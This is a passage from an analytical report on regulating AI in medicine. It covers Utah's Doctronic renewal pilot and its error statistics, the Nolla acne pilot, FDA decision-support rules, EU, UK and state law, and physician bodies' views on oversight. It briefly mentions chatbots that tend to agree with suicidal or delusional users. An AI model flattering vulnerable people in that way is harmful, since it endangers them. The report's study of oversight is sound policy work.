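Even if the 91 and 97 percent figures are accurate, neither would meet Legion's 98 percent requirement. Doctronic might reach a higher rate by escalating more cases, but the company wants to escalate fewer. Co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that it could "tune the system" to approve more medications. That would help some of the 87 patients per 1,000 whose escalations were unnecessary, but it would probably also approve medications for some of the 193 whom doctors wanted to stop.

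Tuning would also produce a system that the doctors had not checked. In a JAMA Health Forum commentary described by TechTarget, Michelle Mello of Stanford warns that once a health system has accepted an AI tool, the vendor may be able to change it significantly with less scrutiny. The state could require Doctronic to run past cases through each new version and to have doctors approve any renewal that the old version would have escalated.

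### What 250 cases without harm can show

About three months into the pilot, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident to the state, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic had analysed cases where its software and doctors disagreed, and rated the risk in each from none to "minor-to-moderate". An outside security test found potential vulnerabilities to deliberate misuse, but the office concluded that the pilot's safeguards substantially limit the risk of harm to typical users.

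When no serious event has been observed, statisticians use the "rule of three" to estimate an upper limit on the true rate by dividing 3 by the number of cases. After 250 renewals without a serious event, one can be about 95 percent confident that the true rate is below 3 ÷ 250, or 1.2 percent.

| Renewals without a serious event | Highest rate still plausible | Serious events per 100,000 renewals at that rate |
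| --- | --- | --- |
| 250 | 1.2% | 1,200 |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 240 |
| 13,000 | 0.023% | 23 |

The true rate could be far lower than any of these figures. But the state plans to stop requiring approval for a whole group of drugs after 250 prescriptions, when it can rule out only rates above 1.2 percent. That may be enough for vitamins, where serious harm is implausible. For anticoagulants, the earlier example with invented numbers suggested requiring about 13,000 clean cases. A pilot in one state is unlikely to wait for that many, so the state will need other safeguards for these drugs.

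The absence of incidents in the first phase is also evidence about the software and a doctor working together. If a doctor stopped a dangerous renewal, the patient came to no harm and the state had no incident to record. A better measure of the software alone is how many of its recommendations would have seriously harmed someone, as judged by doctors before the prescription went out. Some harm takes longer to appear than a 90-day supply lasts, and a patient whose kidneys slowly fail may never think to report it to the website that renewed her tablets.

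The state has no comparable rate for ordinary renewals, which also harm some patients. At three months, it also lacked robust evidence of benefit, because it had scheduled most outcome measures for later phases. It could therefore withdraw approval before learning whether the programme helps people keep taking their drugs. A comparison with similar patients who renew in the usual way would help with both problems, especially if researchers randomly chose which patients to invite.

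### The licensing board's objection

On April 20, 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the state to suspend the programme immediately, in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. They complained that they had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. They also argued that a doctor should use each renewal to reconsider the dose, look for side effects and new interactions, and check that the drug still works. Without this review, they wrote, patients may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The American College of Physicians, which represents specialists in internal medicine, also wrote that renewals are often more complex than they first appear.

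The state refused the next day. Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) points out that a doctor still reviewed every renewal, and concludes that the pilot was "already operating safely at the standard of care". This is a reasonable answer for patients in the first phase, but the board objected to a programme designed to end that review. The board has since set up a working group on AI that meets regularly with the state office and comments on proposals.

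Critics also objected that Doctronic doesn't require a patient's full medical record. In a memorandum dated May 6, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) concedes much of this point. A full record might show failing kidneys, a recent pregnancy, or a new diagnosis of bipolar disorder in someone taking an antidepressant. It might also show that a doctor had stopped a drug whose prescription still looked active in Surescripts. The office accepts that such information matters most in chronic disease, which Doctronic's patients have.

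The office's main defence is that ordinary renewals often happen without this information too. Doctors covering for colleagues approve requests from a queue after limited review, and telehealth doctors renew drugs for patients they have never met. Utah pharmacists can already use their own records to give an emergency refill for 30 days or the quantity last dispensed. Requiring a full record could also exclude people who have no regular doctor, who make up 22 percent of adults in Utah, according to the memorandum.

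The office considered requiring patients to either share their record or book a free telehealth appointment, and also considered leaving the pilot unchanged. It instead recommended requiring Doctronic to encourage patients to do one or the other, and to ask those who decline why. The memorandum cites an estimate that links 125,000 US deaths a year to people not taking drugs as prescribed. Easier renewals could prevent only some of these, since many people stop for other reasons, such as cost.

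It would be unfair to demand more information from Doctronic than from a clinic doing the same job. But an emergency refill is a poor comparison because it is a stopgap, whereas Doctronic can supply 90 days of tablets and then renew the prescription again. The office also argues that compulsory records would add only modest safety, partly because the formulary leaves out drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. This seems to conflict with the formulary itself, which includes lisinopril, spironolactone and levothyroxine, since doctors use blood tests to monitor patients on all three. The office's other reason is that doctors review every renewal, but this applies only during the first phase.

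A better compromise would be to require a recent blood test only for the drugs that need one. A patient could then renew a prescription for allergy tablets without any record, while a patient on spironolactone would need a potassium result from the past few months.

### Extra rules for riskier drugs

The memorandum takes a step in this direction by proposing special rules for several drugs that members of the medical and pharmacy boards had criticised.

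| Drugs | Proposed rule |
| --- | --- |
| Flecainide and similar heart-rhythm drugs | Remove them from the formulary |
| Apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, which prevent clots | Before each refill, ask about bleeding, signs of a brain haemorrhage, interacting drugs and medical procedures, and escalate after any "yes". Limit the first fill to 30 days. Require up-to-date blood tests, a doctor's visit at about day 90 and a doctor's review twice a year after that |
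| Steroids such as prednisone | Never renew a short, tapering course automatically. For long-term use, require a doctor's visit at day 60 and every three months after that |
| Chlorthalidone, a diuretic for high blood pressure | Require a blood test within 30 days of the first refill and a doctor's visit at day 90 |

Flecainide shows why a fill record can be inadequate. It steadies some irregular heartbeats but can cause a fatal one in a patient who has had a heart attack. If the heart attack happened after the last prescription, Surescripts might show only that the patient had collected the tablets on time. The office's list of changes to the agreement confirms that the office removed flecainide. The list doesn't include the rules for the other drugs, so it is unclear whether Doctronic has adopted those rules.

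The rules for anticoagulants replace approval of every refill with escalation and scheduled visits. This could catch much of the danger, because patients can report bruising or a new painkiller, and a blood test can show whether their kidneys are getting worse. But a patient whose blood test is overdue could have a stroke if the programme doesn't renew the drug. Doctronic could use Utah's emergency-refill rule to send the patient back to the pharmacist for a short supply, and book the test at the same time.

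### First prescriptions for acne

On October 5, 2026, Utah announced three more pilots, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). August AI will renew existing prescriptions for stable adults, much as Doctronic does. Expect Fitness will use questionnaires to diagnose women's pelvic floor problems, such as incontinence after childbirth, and draft exercise plans. Physical therapists will review the plans at first. Unlike the renewal pilots, Nolla Health will issue first prescriptions, for acne.

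Nolla's software scores the severity of a patient's acne from photographs taken at five angles, then chooses a treatment from a short list of creams and gels, such as tretinoin and azelaic acid. It is not allowed to prescribe tablets. It must turn away or escalate anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who has severe acne. The state calls these exclusions "hard stops".

In Nolla's first phase, two doctors must approve every prescription before it goes to a pharmacy. In the second, doctors review every prescription after Nolla sends it, and in the third they review at least 10 percent each month. Nolla can advance only if doctors agree with at least 95 percent of its prescriptions and it misses no hard stops.

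Nolla's acne creams are better candidates for automation than Doctronic's apixaban refills by the tests of stakes, reversibility and detectability, even though starting a treatment usually takes more judgment than renewing one. A patient whose skin becomes sore can see the problem and stop using the cream, while a patient on apixaban may not notice internal bleeding until it is dangerous. The 95 percent threshold is also easier to defend for acne than for anticoagulants, because two competent doctors may well choose different creams.

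The more serious errors would be treating someone the software should have turned away, or mistaking another condition for acne. A skin cancer on the face can look like a spot that won't heal, and months of acne treatment would delay its diagnosis. The hard-stop requirement is meant to prevent the first kind of error, but it may be a weaker test than it sounds. If Nolla treats 300 patients and 20 should trigger a hard stop, only those 20 test whether the software catches such patients. It could catch all 20 and still miss about one in seven in the long run. The state could learn more by submitting several hundred test cases that should trigger a hard stop.

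The state could usefully extend two safeguards in Nolla's pilot to Doctronic. The first is that after a severe adverse event, Nolla must tell regulators within 24 hours and resume doctor review of every case before the prescription goes out. Doctronic's original agreement lets the office end the pilot but does not automatically restore doctor review of every case. The second is that outside auditors and academic health organisations will examine Nolla's decision records, which should make the results less dependent on doctors the company pays.

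### Reading one case in ten

If the Doctronic and Nolla pilots reach their last phase, doctors will review only a sample of cases. Suppose a company issues 2,000 renewals in a month and doctors read a random 200. Each dangerous renewal has a 90 percent chance of escaping review. If a software fault makes 20 of the renewals dangerous, the chance that the sample misses all of them is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 percent. If reviewers recognise only half of the dangerous renewals they read, the chance that they catch none rises to 36 percent. A fault that affects two patients a month would probably go unnoticed for several months.

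Doctors could use the same reading time better by choosing cases according to risk, much as the MASAI trial did with mammograms. If 60 of the 2,000 renewals are for anticoagulants, they could read all 60 and a random 140 of the rest (about 7 percent). They should read the anticoagulant renewals within a day or so, because by the end of the month a patient might already have had a serious bleed.

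## What medical-device and AI law requires

Utah could suspend its own licensing rules for Doctronic, but no state can waive federal law. Medical-device law sets out what a company must prove before it sells a product, while licensing and prescribing laws reserve certain acts for people with a licence. Under both kinds of law, the requirements can depend heavily on whether a clinician stands between the software and the patient. In the United States, a program that advises a doctor may need no federal review, while one that gives the same advice to the patient counts as a medical device.

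### How decision support avoids device regulation

The 21st Century Cures Act, which also led to the immediate release of test results, took some decision-support software out of the legal definition of a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the four conditions, all of which the software must meet:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or patterns such as a heart tracing.
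2. It works from ordinary medical information, such as a diagnosis, a laboratory result or a guideline.
3. It gives recommendations to a health care professional without replacing or directing that person's judgment.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that he or she doesn't rely primarily on the software.

Under the fourth condition, software is legally a device if a clinician can't review its reasoning. The FDA recommends that developers meet this condition by identifying the software's inputs, describing in plain language how they built and tested it, and showing what is missing from the patient's data. Software for urgent decisions can't meet the condition, because a clinician probably won't have time to review the reasoning. An alarm for sepsis is therefore a device even though it only alerts a doctor.

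Two of the FDA's examples show how this condition works. A program that ranks chemotherapy drugs for an oncologist is not a device if it provides the studies behind the ranking and shows which of those studies best match the patient, while a program that ranks treatments for depression is a device if it leaves those details out. The FDA's distinction depends on what the doctor can check, even though a wrong chemotherapy drug will often do more harm than a wrong antidepressant.

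Users who can check a recommendation may still miss its errors. CORA's users could check its citations but still abandoned some of their own correct answers. The guidance discusses automation bias but states only that "in some cases" developers may need to test whether their design lets users review the basis for the software's advice. A company could display every source and meet the fourth condition without learning how many errors its users miss.

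Suppose a program looks at two weeks of the woman's home blood-pressure readings and suggests a higher dose to her GP. The FDA treats a single reading as medical information and continuous readings as a pattern, but admits that the two lie on a continuum. In one of its examples, daily step counts are acceptable but glucose readings every 30 minutes are not, so one blood-pressure reading a day is probably acceptable too. If the program sends the new dose to the woman herself, it is a device no matter how rarely she measures her blood pressure. The FDA gives the example of a calculator that tells patients how much insulin to take with a meal.

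The Cures Act also lets the US health secretary bring exempt software back under device regulation after finding that it would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. But this requires a formal order, with notice and a comment period, so it is a poor way to sort the hundreds of programs hospitals might buy.

### What changed in January 2026

Under the FDA's 2022 guidance, software had to offer more than one option to avoid regulation. This could push a developer to add a poor alternative to a good recommendation. The FDA now says it won't enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. For example, a program may suggest one antibiotic, or one diagnosis when the alternatives are highly improbable.

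Lawyers disagree about what this change means. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) describes it as a decision that software with a single recommendation can fall outside the device definition. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the FDA hasn't changed its interpretation of the statute and has only promised not to enforce it. The guidance supports Covington's reading, since a specific directive still fails the third condition. The difference matters to developers because an agency can drop a policy of non-enforcement more easily than Congress can repeal an exemption.

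Covington also points out that the FDA doesn't define "clinically appropriate". Tumour boards often have several reasonable regimens, so a developer whose program names only one would be deciding that the others are inappropriate. A patient who cares most about keeping the feeling in her hands could then lose the option she would have chosen.

The new policy also covers some risk scores. A program may predict a patient's long-term risk of a heart attack from facts such as weight, smoking and blood pressure, but not their risk over the next 24 hours. A calculator like QRISK2 would probably benefit from the policy. Doctors had plenty of time to review QRISK2's scores, yet the fault in the built-in version went unnoticed for seven years.

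The FDA made these changes without asking for public comment. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) describes this as unusual for revisions of this size. The FDA reissued the guidance on January 29 with a small correction. It now treats urgency mainly as a reason why a clinician can't review the advice, which is sensible because reviewers under time pressure seem to rely more on AI.

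### LumineticsCore and diagnosis without a doctor

The FDA can also authorise software that makes a diagnosis by itself. In April 2018 it authorised IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, which screens adults with diabetes for retinopathy. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's eyes, and no clinician has to interpret the photographs. If the software detects more than mild retinopathy, it refers the patient to an eye specialist. If the result is negative, it advises another screening in 12 months.

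Michael Abràmoff, the ophthalmologist who founded the company, and his colleagues tested the system on 900 people at ten primary care sites and published the results in npj Digital Medicine in 2018. For the 819 people with complete results, they compared the software's findings with those of an expert reading centre that used more detailed images.

| | Software referred the patient | Software advised rescreening |
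| --- | --- | --- |
| More than mild retinopathy | 173 | 25 |
| Mild or no retinopathy | 65 | 556 |

The software correctly identified 173 of the 198 people with the disease, a sensitivity of 87.4 percent. It correctly cleared 556 of the 621 people without it, a specificity of 89.5 percent. Both were above the minimums set before the trial, which were 85 percent for sensitivity and 82.5 percent for specificity.

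A specialist examines the people the software refers and would find the 65 false alarms. Nobody examines the 581 people with negative results, though 25 of them, about one in 23, had the disease. Human review therefore corrects only the less harmful kind of error. The next screening is the safeguard against missed disease, and it works because retinopathy usually progresses slowly. The FDA advised against using the system in pregnancy, when the disease can progress quickly, and for people who already have symptoms such as persistent vision loss.

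This arrangement fits the tests of reversibility and detectability well. The trial also measured the software's errors without a doctor correcting them, which is the evidence a regulator needs before letting it work alone. The trial doesn't show whether patients kept more of their sight, which would depend partly on how many of those referred saw a specialist.

### The FDA's two-axis framework

On August 18, 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, which includes language models. The FDA states on its page for the paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, that the paper is not draft or final guidance and does not change policy. The paper also leaves open whether the FDA would need new legal powers to carry out the paper's ideas.

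The framework has two axes. The first describes what the software does, and *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) lists four levels: giving non-directive information, directing someone's action, acting under a clinician's supervision, and acting autonomously. The second describes the consequences if someone relies on a wrong output, from limited to severe. Autonomous software that could do severe harm would presumably be the most closely regulated.

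Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) gives some of the FDA's examples of how risk varies. (Innolitics is a consultancy that helps companies get devices cleared, so it has an interest in the outcome.) Telling someone to use hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low-risk, while advising a person with chest pain whether to go to hospital is high-risk, even though the software only gives information in both cases. Autonomously prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat is less risky than autonomously starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

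Companies can't lower the first score just by changing the wording. According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), advice may become more directive as it gets more specific or personal, even without words like "should". Adding "talk to your doctor" may make no difference.

The placements below are an interpretation, since the FDA hasn't placed these particular programs.

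| Software | What it does | Consequences of a wrong output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbot that explains a biopsy report | Gives information, but directs action if it tells the patient that treatment can wait | Limited for a clumsy definition, severe for a wrong cancer stage |
| Program that recommends chemotherapy to an oncologist | Directs action | Severe |
| Refill agent with a doctor approving each renewal | Acts under supervision | Limited for most statin renewals, severe for anticoagulants |
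| Refill agent with a doctor reading a sample afterwards | Acts autonomously | The same as above |

The chatbot would be hard to place because its conversations can change direction. The woman with the lump might first ask what "grade 2" means and later ask whether she can postpone surgery until after a holiday. Innolitics reports that the FDA would assess realistic conversations for this kind of drift. Neither axis covers how a patient feels when she learns from a program that she has cancer, unless the FDA counts distress as a consequence.

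The grid might not apply to the chemotherapy program, because the framework covers only devices, and under the January guidance a program that shows an oncologist the studies behind its ranking isn't one. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) criticises the FDA's paper for leaving open which generative AI functions count as devices. The FDA's paper also doesn't explain how the grid relates to the existing device classes, which run from I (low risk) to III (high risk).

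A state that treats all of the refill agent's renewals as one activity would place a statin and an anticoagulant at the same position on the framework's first axis, but the two drugs would still differ on the second.

### Testing software like a trainee doctor

Nobody can test a chatbot on every question a patient might ask, so the FDA is considering an approach modelled on medical training, in which examiners test a range of skills and then watch the trainee at work.

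The first stage is benchmarking, which means running standard tests on the finished product without patients. The paper proposes ten areas to test, including recognising emergencies, staying within the permitted task, admitting uncertainty, calculating doses and communicating clearly. For agents, the tests would also check whether the software stops at a human checkpoint before an irreversible action. This is one of the few places where the framework treats reversibility separately from severity.

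The second stage, clinical confirmation, could take five forms. A company might run the software on past patients' data, let it work silently beside clinicians, test it with actors as patients, ask clinicians to judge its handling of real cases, or conduct a prospective study. The riskiest products would presumably need the most demanding evidence, but Covington notes that the paper doesn't match methods to regions of the grid.

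The choice of comparison could also decide whether a product passes. Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026) reports that the FDA might compare software with a panel of qualified clinicians or with "a median clinician in practice". Suppose the median doctor gets 3 percent of orders wrong and a careful panel gets 1 percent wrong. Software with a 2 percent error rate would pass if compared with the median doctor but fail if compared with the panel. The median is a reasonable standard if the software would replace an ordinary appointment, but a hospital that already has a tumour board should require a higher one.

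The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Monitoring could include repeating the benchmarks and having independent clinicians review samples of real conversations. Innolitics strongly supports this, arguing that a study before launch tests one version of the software while monitoring can find faults that nobody predicted.

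The argument is sound for reversible errors. Suppose a program makes no serious errors in 500 test cases. Its true rate could still be as high as 0.6 percent. If 10,000 patients use it in the first month and nobody notices a problem until the end, up to about 60 of them could suffer a serious error. With acne creams, the company can contact those patients and change the treatment, but with chemotherapy doses, monitoring would mostly count patients who had already been injured. Lenz also observes that the FDA has offered a similar trade for other devices but has been reluctant to make it in practice.

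### Comments on the discussion paper

The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the largest US business federation, sent one of the more detailed responses. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), it supports the two axes but wants objective criteria and worked examples for placing a product on them. It warns that sharp boundaries could lead companies to design around the categories instead of reducing risk. It would also rather test specific tasks than certify general "competency", which might suggest that software has a doctor's breadth of ability.

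The Chamber opposes treating software as riskier just because patients use it. Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains the FDA's concern that patients know less and may not recognise an error. The Chamber has a point, since a program that helps a patient prepare for an appointment is less dangerous than one that immediately changes her dose. But the FDA's concern applies to any program whose advice nobody else will see before the patient acts on it.

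*Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that health care provider groups want the FDA to hold developers responsible for safety and performance, arguing that developers are best equipped to evaluate their own tools. That argument is hard to reconcile with the fourth condition for decision support, which assumes that an individual doctor can evaluate each recommendation.

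Congress may change which AI products the FDA oversees. A draft bill from Senator Bill Cassidy would specify which products fall under the FDA and which under the government's health technology office, according to ExecutiveGov's *Senate Draft Bill Seeks Inputs on Healthcare AI Oversight*. Cassidy is accepting comments until December 1, 2026.

### Whether software may prescribe

FDA clearance doesn't give software the right to prescribe. Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a pharmacist may dispense a prescription drug only when a practitioner "licensed by law to administer such drug" has prescribed it. States issue those licences to people. Utah has promised not to enforce its licensing rules against Doctronic, but that may not be the same as licensing the software, so it is unclear whether a renewal that no doctor approved satisfies federal law. Prescribers of controlled substances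 generally need a federal registration too.

H.R. 238, a bill in the House of Representatives, would let AI qualify as a practitioner who can prescribe drugs if the state authorises it and the FDA has approved, cleared or authorised the technology. ABC News' *Bill Would Allow AI to Prescribe Drugs* (2025) reports that Representative David Schweikert introduced the bill in January 2025 and that a similar bill from 2023 never left committee. The new bill seems not to have had a vote.

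The bill is very short and doesn't specify which drugs AI could prescribe, in what settings, or whether a doctor must review the prescriptions. Stephan Fihn, a physician at the University of Washington, told MedPage Today that the bill seemed to cover both very low-risk and very high-risk drugs. States and the FDA could add limits, but the bill wouldn't require them to treat an acne cream differently from an anticoagulant.

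The FDA's TEMPO pilot, announced in December 2025, concerns device rules, not prescribing law, so a company in the pilot would still need a licensed person to prescribe any drug. Selected companies may supply digital health devices for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes, chronic pain and depression before the FDA has authorised them for that use, provided they collect data on how patients do and report it to the agency. The devices are for patients in ACCESS, a Medicare programme that pays care organisations according to results. TEMPO is therefore a small test of accepting less evidence before use in exchange for monitoring during use, in patients who already have a care organisation responsible for them.

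### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

European law has no exemption like the one in the Cures Act. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment is generally a medical device whether a doctor or a patient reads its output. The EU's Medical Device Regulation puts most such software in at least class IIa. The software moves to class IIb if a decision based on it could cause a serious deterioration in health or a surgical intervention, and to class III if the decision could cause death or an irreversible deterioration in health.

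Any device that contains AI and needs an outside body to assess it, as these three classes do, is also "high-risk" under the EU's AI Act. Article 14 of the Act requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
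- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

These abilities resemble the steps a doctor needs to catch an error. The safe state matters for machines such as surgical robots, which can't always just freeze. A separate article requires hospitals and other users to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

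Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires oversight measures that suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting, but it doesn't require a human in the loop. An insulin pump with alarms, limits and a way to switch off automatic dosing could comply without anyone approving a dose. The Act requires two people to confirm a result only when a system identifies someone remotely by their face or another physical feature. It has no equivalent rule for chemotherapy, where the second check comes from professional standards.

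The wording about automation bias is also weak. A hospital could satisfy it with a training course, and training didn't fully protect the physicians in the Pakistani trial. Article 14 would protect patients better if regulators interpreted "effectively" as requiring providers to measure how often overseers catch errors.

None of these duties applies yet. An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* in The National Law Review. The new dates are December 2, 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. The earlier date covers some other health care uses, such as triaging emergency patients and deciding who is eligible for public health services. The Medical Device Regulation already applies, so medical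 AI is still regulated during the delay.

### A right to human intervention under the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The article makes exceptions for contracts, specific laws and explicit consent. Such decisions can generally use health data only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest.

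A program that changed the woman's tablets without a clinician would probably fall under Article 22, though someone could argue that a small dose change isn't significant enough. Even if she gave explicit consent, the clinic would have to let her obtain human intervention, express her view and contest the decision, which is close to a right to human review on request.

A decision can fall under Article 22 even if a doctor signs off on it. European data protection authorities have advised that human involvement must be meaningful, which requires someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, producing a treatment score that doctors almost always follow might count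 as an automated decision. No similar ruling seems to exist for medicine, and a court might give more weight to a doctor's professional duties than to a bank clerk's.

### The position in the United Kingdom

In Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) still oversees medical software mainly under regulations from 2002. These cover both decision support and autonomous systems, but they put much software in the lowest class, where manufacturers can declare their own products compliant. The MHRA plans to move more software into higher classes. In September 2025 it also set up a national commission to advise on new rules for AI in health care.

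Current rules don't require a clinician to approve each output. DERM, made by the British company Skin Analytics, examines magnified photographs of skin lesions and can clear some patients of suspected cancer without a dermatologist's review. It has European class III certification, which Britain accepts. In 2025 NICE recommended it for use in the NHS for three years while researchers collect more evidence. As with LumineticsCore, the patients who most need protection are those the software wrongly clears, but a missed melanoma can become incurable before anyone examines it again.

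The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed the British version of Article 22 for many automated decisions. It kept stricter limits for significant decisions that use health data, along with the right to human intervention.

### State laws that reserve acts for humans

Some US states reserve certain clinical acts for people. An Illinois law in force since August 2025 prohibits using AI to conduct therapy, make independent therapeutic decisions or detect clients' emotions and mental states. A licensed professional may use AI to draft a treatment plan but must review and approve it. AI may also help with administrative work such as scheduling. Each violation carries a fine of up to $10,000.

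The law reflects a real danger, since a chatbot that tends to agree with people could respond badly to someone who is suicidal or delusional. But it applies equally to a student who wants help with mild exam nerves, and it doesn't ensure that he will find a therapist. He might turn instead to a general-purpose chatbot that doesn't claim to offer therapy and may have fewer safeguards than a product designed for therapy.

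California has a weaker requirement for messages. A clinic that sends a patient clinical information written by generative AI must disclose this in the message and explain how to reach a person, unless a licensed provider has read and reviewed it. That exemption suits a surgeon who carefully corrects a draft about a biopsy, but the clinic can't easily tell this surgeon from one who glances at forty drafts and sends them all. Texas requires practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to review the records the AI creates, and careful review is hard to verify there too.

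### Whether the rules follow the stakes

A program that ranks chemotherapy drugs for oncologists can avoid US device regulation by showing its sources. A program that recommends acne creams directly to patients is a device under US law, although the FDA may choose not to enforce its rules against low-risk software. The EU would probably put the chemotherapy program in class III and the acne program in class IIa. For these two programs, EU classification depends on the stakes and reversibility of the decision, while US regulation depends mostly on who reads the output.

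The American boundary has a rationale, since oncologists can recognise errors that patients can't, and regulating every guideline lookup tool would delay useful software. The rule on urgent decisions also helps, because it withholds the exemption where review is least likely to work. But Congress and the FDA treat the opportunity to review a recommendation as sufficient protection, however much harm a missed error could do. The August framework would improve matters for devices, but not for software that falls outside the definition of a device.

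The FDA could narrow this gap without asking for a full trial of every program. For software that recommends treatments with severe or irreversible risks, it could expect developers to plant errors in realistic cases and report how many the intended users catch. A program whose users caught nearly all the errors would have a good claim to the exemption. If oncologists caught only a third, the company would have to redesign the display or show that the software is accurate enough to need less checking. The FDA already recommends usability testing in some situations, so it might be able to start by specifying which ones. Making the test compulsory would probably take an act of Congress.

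## Professional duties and liability

Medical device law governs what a company may sell. Once a clinic uses the product on a patient, professional bodies have views on what the doctor owes that patient, and courts decide who pays for an injury. Both the professional bodies and the courts have long assumed that a human makes the clinical decision.

### The AMA's four questions

The American Medical Association's framework of October 13, 2026 covers AI agents that perform clinical functions. According to Kallur's summary, a clinic should answer four questions about each agent.

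The first question is what the agent does, for which patients and in what setting. "Renews apixaban for adults with atrial fibrillation who have taken it for a year" would be specific enough to test. "Renews prescriptions" would be too vague, because statins and anticoagulants carry very different risks.

The clinic should then examine the evidence that the agent can do this, including its performance, safety, clinical benefit, uncertainty and fit with the clinic's own patients. It should also consider what happens if the agent fails, and examine the evidence more closely when a failure would do more harm.

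The third question is what the agent may do and who supervises it. *AMA releases governance framework for agentic AI in healthcare* (Vaidya, 2026) explains that agents need particular care because they can complete several steps without a human, so a wrong decision may harm a patient before a clinician can intervene. A clinic might let an agent collect blood results and draft an apixaban renewal, but not send it.

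The AMA would assign accountability according to each party's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm. By that standard, a doctor who has 30 seconds per renewal and can't see the patient's blood tests should bear little accountability.

Under the AMA's framework, clinical authority "should be earned through evidence" and must be maintained through performance. After an update to the model, a clinic could therefore return to approving every renewal. But the AMA doesn't specify how much evidence is needed for a given level of authority, so a company with 250 clean renewals and one with 13,000 could both claim to have earned it. KFF's *Rules Governing Human Oversight of AI in Health Care* (2026) notes that the framework sets no requirements for doctors or developers, although the AMA says that the framework's questions will guide its own work on liability, licensing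 and regulation.

Other AMA statements sound stricter. Pierce's *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert* reports that the AMA's House of Delegates adopted policies in June 2026 calling for regulations that require any AI in health care to be physician-led. TechTarget's *AMA takes aim at AI prior auth* quotes John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, as saying that AI "cannot replace physician judgment" and that there must always be "meaningful physician oversight". The AMA's *Who can be licensed as a physician?* gives the answer "Not AI".

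These statements fit the framework if a doctor can oversee software by setting its limits and reading a sample of its decisions, but they conflict with it if Whyte's remark that physicians "have to be in the loop" means approving every case. The AMA may not have settled this question. *AMA adopts policy pushing back on AI* (2026) reports that its delegates also considered a resolution to study how to regulate and license autonomous AI. A framework the AMA published in August with the Digital Medicine Society states that "the objective is not to preserve every task physicians perform today" (TechTarget's *AMA, DiMe launch AI framework for physicians amid rapid tech progress*). The AMA is firmest in opposing insurers' use of autonomous software to replace a physician's review.

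### Other professional bodies

The World Medical Association (WMA), a federation of national medical associations, revised its statement on AI in October 2025. The revised statement calls for a physician in the loop, with a licensed doctor keeping final authority over the patient's care.

Britain's General Medical Council (GMC) licenses doctors and can strike them off, so they have more reason to follow its guidance than a statement of principles. The GMC holds doctors responsible for the decisions they take when they use AI. Under its *Good medical practice*, doctors should also issue prescriptions, including repeats, only when they know enough about the patient's health and are satisfied that the drug meets the patient's needs. A GP who signs forty AI-drafted renewals without looking at them would probably breach that rule even if all forty were correct.

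The American Society of Clinical Oncology (ASCO) published six principles for AI in 2024. It wants developers to take responsibility for their models and doesn't want AI to replace human interaction in cancer care. Its drug safety standards are more specific than these principles and require a licensed practitioner to sign every chemotherapy order.

| Body | Must a doctor approve each case? | May oversight shrink as evidence grows? |
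| --- | --- | --- |
| AMA framework | No | Yes |
| WMA | Apparently, for diagnosis and treatment | It makes no provision for this |
| GMC | Yes, for anything the doctor prescribes | It has no general rule |
| ASCO | Yes, for chemotherapy orders | Not under the current drug standards |

The GMC regulates doctors, so its rules barely cover a prescription that no doctor signed. American state medical boards have the same problem. KFF reports that their federation convened a group in early October to draft advice on software that diagnoses or prescribes with little or no supervision. The advice won't bind the boards, but they or state legislators could adopt it.

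### What an injured patient has to prove

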